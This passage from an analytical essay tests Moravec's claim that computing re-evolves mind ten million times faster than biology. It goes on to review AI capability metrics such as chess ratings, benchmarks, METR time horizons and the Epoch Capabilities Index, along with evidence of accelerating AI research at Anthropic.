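| Amphibians | a few million | 370 million | 1965 |
| Small mammals | several hundred million | 220 million | after 1985 |
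| Early primates | several billion | just under 65 million | 1995 |
| Apes | 20 billion | 30 million | 2000 |
| Humans | 100 billion | present | 2005 (forecast) |

Brains grew from 300 neurons to 100 billion, a factor of about 330 million, or 28 doublings. Over 570 million years, that is one doubling every 20 million years. Computers made the same 28 doublings in the 65 years from 1940 to 2005, or one every 2.3 years. Because both series start and end at the same numbers, the ratio of the two rates is 570 million years divided by 65 years, or just under nine million, which Moravec rounded to ten million.

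Moravec expected 100 billion bits of working memory, or 12.5 gigabytes, to be standard in computers by 2005, but ordinary personal computers did not have that much until the late 2010s. Moving the date to 2018 lowers the ratio to about seven million.

Moravec also compared the behaviour of robots and animals. He likened the light-seeking "tortoises" that William Grey Walter built around 1950 to bacteria, a corridor-cruising robot of the early 1960s to a paramecium, and his own laboratory's robots of 2000 to guppies. Evolution took roughly three billion years to get from bacteria to fish, so by this comparison robots developed 60 million times faster. The comparison is loose, because a robot that can map a room does little else that a guppy does. It also gives a ratio several times higher than the one based on counting bits and neurons.

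### Bits, neurons and the largest animals

The alignment of one bit with one neuron has no basis in biology. Moravec called it arbitrary and pointed out that shifting it would not change the slope. If one neuron equaled 1,000 bits, computers would catch up with each animal later, but computer memory would still double every 2.3 years.

The alignment does affect estimates of how far machines have come. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) placed the brain's memory in its synapses, the connections between neurons. At one byte each, 100 trillion synapses hold 8,000 times the later essay's figure of 100 billion bits. By that measure, computers doubling their memory every 2.3 years would match a human brain in about 2035, not 2005.

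Using memory instead of speed makes little difference to the rate. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2007), gives the median memory and speed of computers by decade. Memory rose from 3,700 bits in the 1940s to 16 billion in 2000 to 2006, doubling every 2.6 years. Speed doubled about every two years. Compared with a doubling time of 20 million years for neurons, memory doubled about eight million times as fast and speed about ten million times as fast. The check is not entirely independent, because one of Nordhaus's performance measures uses a formula of Moravec's.

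Moravec counted only the largest nervous systems of each period and treated computers the same way, which makes the comparison fair. But a count of typical animals would show little growth since the Cambrian, because many roundworms still have about 300 neurons.

He also departed from his own rule by using the mammals of 220 million years ago, which did not have the largest brains of their time. By his account, the dinosaurs around them had several billion neurons, about ten times as many. If dinosaurs replace mammals in the table, the largest nervous systems doubled every 15 million years until dinosaurs appeared, then barely grew for 150 million years. Had the earlier rate continued, some animals would have had trillions of neurons by the time an asteroid killed the dinosaurs off. The average of 20 million years per doubling does not show this slowdown.

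The last rows of the table lead to humans, although humans do not have the most neurons. An African elephant has about 257 billion, three times as many as a person, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Moravec himself wrote in the 1970s that some dolphins had had brains as heavy as a human's for several times as long as people had. Ending the series with the elephant would add only one or two doublings and hardly change the ratio, but it would make "re-evolving mind" a strange description of what the series measures.

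The ten-million-fold figure is therefore quite robust as a comparison of growth in size. Moravec needed a separate argument to connect size with ability.

### How much computing a brain is worth

That argument starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand it unusually well, and programmers have written software that does a similar job. Moravec reasoned as follows. The optic nerve has a million fibres, each reporting on edges or movement in one small patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

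1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is a flat, highly specialised structure and may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. He also noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Using that ratio should lower Moravec's estimate by a factor of 10 to 100, although Sandberg wrote that it would raise it. For his own rough calculation, he divided the cortex into 100 million columns with 10^14 links between them. At 100 signals a second per link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

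Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than the number of neurons, because evolution can as easily build two small neurons as one twice as large. He also thought counting signals was a mistake, since what matters is the result of a computation and not "the fuss in doing it". This is reasonable if the goal is a program that does the brain's job efficiently. Copying a particular brain would take far more computing power, and the estimate of 10^18 operations a second that Lawrence cites is for simulation.

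Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold over about 25 years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls starting in the early 1970s with 10^12 operations a second, from a count of switching operations in the brain. In the 1980s he used the retina and the number of neurons to get 10^13, and in the 1990s he switched to volume and got 10^14. If computing power doubles every one to two years, a hundredfold error in the estimate moves the forecast date for computers to match the brain by 7 to 13 years. That is a modest error for a forecast three decades ahead, which helps explain how Moravec could be so unsure about the brain and still forecast hardware well.

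### The forecast against hardware in 2026

Moravec predicted in 1998 that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000 (about $2,000 in today's money).

The hardware arrived on schedule, judged by its price. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second. Bit-operations are the number of operations multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, so a dollar bought about 175 billion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At that price, hardware capable of Moravec's 10^14 operations a second cost about $570.

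This comparison makes the forecast look somewhat better than it should. Epoch AI's figures are for peak performance and leave out the rest of the computer, and most of the chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Moravec's instructions also typically worked on 32-bit numbers, which AI chips process much more slowly than shorter ones. But home computers also meet the stricter 32-bit test. The Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card that launched at $1,999 in January 2025, can in theory do about 105 trillion 32-bit operations a second.

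Moravec thought that matching a brain would also take a megabyte of memory for each MIPS, the ratio computers had always had, or 100 terabytes in all. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of that, and 100 terabytes of working memory would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Memory is scarce even for the largest buyers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes the fast memory used in AI chips as perhaps the tightest limit on their production in late 2025.

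AI's abilities have developed in a different order from what Moravec expected. In his 2000 essay, he predicted that robots would retrace the evolution of vertebrates. By about 2010, the first broadly competent robots would have lizard-like minds and do almost any simple chore. Mouselike and then monkeylike robots would follow, and only the fourth generation, with 100 million MIPS, would be able to abstract and generalise. No robot could do almost any simple chore in 2010, but AI's abstract reasoning is now good enough for research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

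Nobody could have trained such systems on a $1,000 computer. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A machine doing 10^14 operations a second would need 160,000 years for that. Moravec foresaw that manufacturers would train programs on large computers and copy the results into cheap ones, and suggested that the large ones might be 1,000 times as powerful. Even one of those would have needed 160 years. He was roughly right about the price of computing but underestimated how much of it learning would require.

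### The long stall

Moravec attributed AI's limited progress to the computers that ran AI programs. By his account, general computing power grew about a hundred thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but those computers stayed at around 1 MIPS, which he considered barely enough for an insect.

AI researchers kept getting the same 1 MIPS mostly because the budget for each machine shrank about as fast as computing became cheaper. In the 1960s, Moravec writes, defence funding after Sputnik gave them access to $10 million supercomputers. They had to make do with $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later. Weapons laboratories, which had started with similar machines, kept buying new supercomputers.

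Opinion was also a factor. Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

The stall ended around 1990, when machines could hardly get any cheaper and buyers began to get more power for the same money. AI programs could use 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In those years computers began to read text and recognise speech reliably, and robot vehicles drove across the United States. The timing fits Moravec's view that hardware had been limiting AI.

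The economist Robin Hanson doubted that progress depends on how much computing power each researcher has. If it did, he asked, why not fire most of the researchers and give supercomputers to the rest? He also noted that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess precisely because these fields needed so much computing. Progress there showed little about problems that depended on how much knowledge a program contained.

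Moravec answered the first point with a small model. In it, 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers, each with a machine a hundred times as powerful, have the necessary hardware in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He wrote that information technology was repeating the evolution of nervous systems at ten million times the speed because hundreds of thousands of people were contributing to it. This is a considerable concession, because it makes the rate depend on the size of the workforce as well as on the nature of computers.

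Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 19 milestone machine-learning systems from 1952 to 2010, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train each one. It doubled about every 21 months, with no sign of a thirty-year pause. This growth is compatible with a stall in computer speed, because training compute also depends on how long a computer runs. On this trend, a milestone system in 1990 took about 10^11 operations to train. A 1-MIPS computer could do that in a little over a day, or in under two weeks if each operation took ten instructions. Early systems used so little computing that researchers could increase it a great deal without buying a faster machine.

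For the digital time argument, the stall matters more than its exact cause. Throughout those 30 years, the memory of large computers was growing millions of times faster than brains had grown. Yet in 1980 the Stanford Cart, a robot that Moravec worked on, still took five hours to cross 30 metres. Someone who used the ten-million-fold figure in 1960 to predict AI progress would have been badly wrong for a generation.

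### Computing per dollar

Nordhaus measured computing power against manual calculation, with one unit equal to adding two five-digit numbers by hand in about seven seconds. Between 1850 and 2006, the price of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Nearly all the fall came after 1944, when the trend changed abruptly. Before then, mechanical calculators had improved only about as fast as the rest of the economy.

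Nordhaus found that the price of computing fell by 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64% a year after that. These are logarithmic rates, so the computing a dollar could buy doubled every 1.9 years in the first period and every 1.1 years in the second. The decline slowed for a stretch in the 1970s, which he could not explain.

Moravec saw the same acceleration and thought doubling times might shrink further, but they have since lengthened. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 and found that computing kept getting cheaper, but more slowly from the mid-2010s. One difficulty was heat. Until about 2004, engineers could double the number of transistors on a chip without using more power. When they no longer could, clock speeds stalled, and manufacturers turned to chips that run many operations in parallel.

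Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. There was almost no growth until mid-2024, then a rapid rise as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI puts the doubling time since the early 2010s at about 2.5 years. Developers also gained speed by using shorter numbers, going from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, but there is little room to shorten them further.

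Computing per dollar is improving no faster than it did in the decades after the Second World War, but the amount of computing used to train AI models has grown much faster since 2010 than it did before.

### Training compute and the money behind it

Sevilla and colleagues found that the doubling time for training compute fell from 21 months to about six around 2010, when neural networks with many layers took over the field. The largest models, which companies began to build in late 2015, used far more compute, but that compute doubled only about every ten months. Sevilla and colleagues warned that the slower rate might be noise, since it rested on only 16 models. More recent data suggest that it was noise, or at least did not last. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

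The table sets these doubling times against the 20 million years that the largest nervous systems took to double.

| Quantity | Period | Doubling time | Times faster than brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of large computers (Moravec) | 1940–2005 | 2.3 years | 9 million |
| Computing per dollar (Nordhaus) | 1945–1980 | 1.9 years | 11 million |
| Computing per dollar (Nordhaus) | 1980–2006 | 1.1 years | 18 million |
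| AI chip performance per dollar (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 12 million |
| Training compute (Sevilla and colleagues) | 1952–2010 | 21 months | 11 million |
| Training compute (Epoch AI) | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 46 million |

Only the first row compares two sizes, because a brain has no price and the compute used to train a model is closer to a lifetime of learning than to a number of neurons.

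Most of the recent growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models rises 3.5-fold a year. Multiplied by a 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, that gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold growth. The figures cover slightly different years, so the match is partly luck, but on this reckoning spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth, measured in doublings.

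Spending cannot grow this fast for long. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It also reports that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic from $40 billion a year to about $2.5 trillion, or around 8% of current US economic output.

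Two other sources of growth are limited. Developers have lengthened training runs by a factor of about 1.4 each year, and Epoch AI credits this with about a third of the growth since 2018. But runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and methods appear in the meantime, and on current trends the largest runs will reach that length around 2027. Developers can also use a larger share of the world's chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year while training compute grows fivefold, so the largest run's share of the supply doubles every year. At that rate, a share of 5% today would reach 100% in a little over four years.

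The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that training runs would use about 3,000 times more compute by 2030 if the trend continued. This is possible but would require several years of unusually fast growth in spending, whereas Moravec's series has continued for decades because computing kept getting cheaper.

### Getting more out of the same computing

Better software reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of how fast this algorithmic efficiency improves vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale, estimates about nine times a year at the frontier, with a range of 3 to 40. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model that achieves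 a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, of which about threefold comes from better algorithms.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed to train a model to a given ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times. It also gives a reason to doubt this estimate. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so at tenfold a year it should have needed about a million times less compute for the same ability, but the two designs do not look different enough to explain so large a reduction.

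Better data probably explains part of the gap. Developers now filter their training text carefully and add text written by other models, and a small model can learn from a larger one at a fraction of the cost. The rest may come from improvements that grow with scale. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured progress is of this kind, it comes from running a few good ideas on ever larger computers and would slow if training compute stopped growing. However, Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data helped.

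Combining growth in compute with growth in efficiency would make the comparison with brains uneven, because it would count improvements in design for machines and ignore them for animals. Fivefold growth in compute and tenfold growth in efficiency would make a fiftyfold increase each year, which is a doubling about every two months and over 100 million times the rate of brain growth. Evolution clearly improved the wiring of brains as well as their size, though nobody has worked out how fast. Moravec noted that crows can recognise up to seven objects without counting them, while people manage three or four, even though a crow's brain is about a hundredth the size of a human's.

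## How fast AI capabilities have grown since the 1950s

Chess gives the longest record of how much better AI became at a task, which growth in computing power does not show. The rules have stayed the same, and one rating scale covers both people and programs. The strongest program of 1956 had a rating of about 800, a beginner's level, according to a later estimate (the US Chess Federation adopted the rating system only in 1960). In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, with a rating above 2,700, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match.

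The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system. A player with a lead of d points over an opponent can expect to score

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again. The same 41 years of progress look quite different depending on the unit.

| Measure | Change from 1956 to 1997 | Pattern |
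|---|---|---|
| Rating | 800 to 2,700 | adds 46 points a year |
| Odds against a fixed opponent | up 56,000-fold | doubles every 2.6 years |
| Positions searched | up ten-million-fold | doubles every 1.8 years |
| Expected score against a champion rated 2,800 | 0.001% to 36% | near zero for decades, then a rapid rise |

Both "steady" and "exponential" can accurately describe this progress. The expected scores also explain why computer chess seemed to arrive suddenly. A program whose rating rose by a steady 46 points a year would have scored only about 8% against the champion in 1990, but 36% in 1997.

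This took a ten-million-fold increase in search, or about 23 doublings, so each doubling came with an average gain of roughly 80 rating points. Better programming accounted for some of that gain, so search alone added less.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units of a constant size. One degree Celsius is the same step in temperature anywhere on the scale, but a test can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. To say that AI is improving exponentially, or hitting a wall, one needs a scale of ability with equal units, and Lewis finds that no such scale exists.

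The objection seems right about ability in general. A rate in a stated unit can still be useful, since the odds of winning matter to players. But the third premise of the digital time argument requires one quantity that applies to both machines and living things. Chess ratings don't apply to early primates, so there is no evolutionary rate to compare with 46 points a year.

### Slow decades and the years after 2012

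Chess programs kept improving through two periods in which the rest of the field struggled. In a 1973 report for the British government, the mathematician James Lighthill judged AI's results disappointing, and funding fell. Interest revived in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Interest collapsed again at the end of the decade, when companies found these systems expensive to maintain and easy to break.

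Progress became much faster around 2012, about when training compute began doubling every six months. In that year's ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to identify the object in each photograph. A neural network called AlexNet succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 74% for the runner-up. By 2015 the best network succeeded more than 96% of the time.

AI systems that scored well on tests were not always useful. By 2018, language models had beaten the human score on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes.

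### Tests that models outgrow

Most measures of recent progress are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that developers give to one model after another. A benchmark can measure progress only over a limited range of ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics, where random guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Over the next two years, scores rose only 3.8 points, to 90.2%.

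MMLU scores nearly stopped rising in 2023 because models were close to the highest meaningful score, so the test no longer measured further improvement in AI well. About 6.5% of the test's questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%.

Researchers replaced an earlier test with harder ones, such as Humanity's Last Exam, which appeared in early 2025. According to Lee, the best model scored 13.4% when the exam was released, and the leading model in April 2026 scored 44.7%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model could use tools, which may explain part of the latest increase.

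FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

These scores imply that the odds of success rose almost 800-fold. Under the chess rating formula, with the problems treated as opponents, that is a gain of nearly 1,200 points, which took chess programs 25 years. But when most problems in a test are about equally hard, a modest improvement can let a model solve nearly all of them at once. Epoch AI chose the Tier 4 problems to be uniformly very hard, so these figures don't show that AI improved at mathematics more than 20 times as fast as it had at chess. They do show that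 models went from failing almost all such problems to solving almost all of them in little more than a year.

### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems avoid one weakness of benchmarks, because a model cannot have seen their answers in training. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. In the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results, 32 were resolved, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

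djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can settle a famous conjecture without much new theory. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

This is one of the few measures that use the same unit for people and machines. Thirty-two problems in six months is a rate of 64 a year, which is 16 times the previous record and about 70 times the average since 1992. Both ratios are very large for any science, but far smaller than the ratios in the millions that come from comparing computers with evolution.

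The unit is imperfect because mentions in papers measure how much mathematicians talk about a problem, which is related to its difficulty but not the same. At 64 a year, the other 68 problems on the list would run out in about 13 months, so the rate has to fall soon even if AI keeps improving, unless someone draws up a new list.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, found a way to compare models whose abilities differ too much for any single benchmark. GPT-2, for example, could barely write a coherent paragraph, while later models write complex programs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed tracking models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has five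 steps.

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically.
2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. Each AI model attempts every task six times.
4. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time t that a person needs.
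5. It finds the point h where the curve crosses 50%, which is the model's 50% time horizon, and plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates.

The curve in step 4 has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the chess formula again, with the task as the opponent and the logarithm of its length as the opponent's rating. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. The model's 80% time horizon is then a quarter of its 50% horizon, so a model that succeeds half the time at two-hour tasks succeeds four times in five at half-hour ones.

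A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work alone. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being even on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

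Lee gives these horizons for leading models as of April 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew 5,400-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-5. Lewis thinks questions like whether GPT-5's tasks are 5,400 times harder have no answer, and it seems odd to call a three-hour task exactly three times as hard as a one-hour one. The unit at least has a practical meaning, because employers pay for working time.

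METR first reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covered other areas, such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so no single number describes what AI can do.

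In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its estimates after expanding its test set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. The estimated doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, or about 3.6-fold growth a year. The estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 was 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year.

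Part of that change came from the tasks, not the models. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for the newer GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the line steeper. METR thinks the new set is better but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different quantity. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimated times for the other 26.

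*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revision, put the current pace of growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Developers could expand this training with little extra computing while it used a small part of their computing budget. The essay predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once the training used a large part of that budget.

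### When the tasks ran out

Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours was twice that of the previous leader, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. But METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, so at one doubling every seven months, the range spans more than two years of progress.

The interval is wide because the method can't locate the upper end of the curve without tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, which took people about 30 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to eight hours or to 20. In May 2026, METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

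METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do it.

METR published new measurements in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) focus on abilities that bear on AI research itself and conclude that these are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, so the slowdown the forum essay expected has not clearly arrived.

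Models did much worse on work that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. There is no quick way to check whether a new research direction is good.

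This supports part of Witkin's earlier criticism in *Against the METR graph*, which argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace skilled workers. The benchmark's tasks involve no other people or agents, rarely penalize mistakes and seldom require using scarce resources well. Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people.

The complaint about realism is fair, and METR makes a similar point. A related METR study, summarised in its *Notes*, found that the software's maintainers would not have been satisfied with about half of the code changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. But Witkin goes too far in doubting that the time horizon shows anything meaningful. If all the human times were three times too long, every horizon would shrink by the same factor and the doubling time would not change. The error would distort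 the trend only if that factor varied with task length.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks instead of timing people. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single level of capability and each benchmark a single level of difficulty. It also assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between the two, again along an S-shaped curve. It then finds the levels that best fit the known scores. Because different models are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, a 2023 model and a 2026 model can be compared on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

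The ECI rises roughly linearly, while the time horizon rises exponentially. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, if the ECI gains a constant number of points a year, the time horizon doubles at a constant interval. Chess ratings work similarly, since a fixed gain in rating multiplies a player's odds by a fixed factor.

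Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up since 2023 by fitting different curves to four measures and checking how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Progress sped up on three of the four, including the ECI and the METR horizon. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three times as steep. This evidence suggests that progress sped up because developers found a better method, rather than accelerating smoothly.

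### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. METR had examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. The scores came from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

METR compared how steeply the scores of successive models rose before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index had been gaining 10 points a year, it would now be gaining 19. At five points per doubling, the time horizon would then double in a little over three months instead of six.

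METR's overall judgment was more cautious than that interval implies. It concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

Unreleased models made a large difference. The data included three that had finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had recently published an estimate of 1.7 without the newest of these. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that one could still argue from the public models alone for a single jump in early 2026 and no change in the trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had made that case about Claude Mythos, a single data point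 whose scores might have come from an unusual increase in training compute. Three more models above the old trend line make a one-off jump much less likely.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly to assist people rather than to work alone. Staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this figure little weight because it came from casual polls and because speeding up individual researchers does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further reasons for doubt. AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real gain, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have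 been unusually slow.

Naam similarly objects that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the speed-up. This need not contradict METR on training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. But their finding makes the 80% figure harder to accept without seeing the evidence.

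METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The terms of access allowed the company to remove anything that was not already public. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the redactions include most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

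Anthropic had some reason to prefer a low estimate. Its safety policy calls for stronger precautions once AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and in August the company said it had not reached that point. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This makes METR's finding more credible than a number produced by the company alone. The 1.9 figure is good evidence that one company's scores on checkable tasks began to rise faster. It is much less certain what caused this and whether it holds for other companies or for work that is hard to check.

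### Real work inside the companies

Naam compared the benchmark trends with records of what AI agents do inside OpenAI and Google. At Google, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure was 16 minutes, after Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates from ECI scores and METR's trend were roughly six hours for Google, or 41 times as long, and nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long.

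Some of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. Its testers are skilled but new to the project, as a freelance contractor would be, and someone who knows the code well might finish up to ten times faster. A task that takes the contractor nine hours could then take OpenAI's own researchers one hour. The messiness of real work is a plausible explanation for the remaining factor of three or four.

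A constant 33-fold gap would only mean a delay of less than two years, since it equals about five doublings at four months each. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

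The two accounts are compatible. Fitting METR's curve to those success rates, with each range represented by its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, close to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. A fit to two points is very rough, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. But the fit shows how agents can get much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones. If so, METR's observation that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends on benchmarks may not hold for real work.

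Company records also have weaknesses. Someone has to estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and the mix of tasks can change. Researchers who come to trust an agent may give it harder work, which would lower its success rate even as it improved. The average also doesn't show large differences between kinds of work: OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

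## Measuring rates of change across different spans of time

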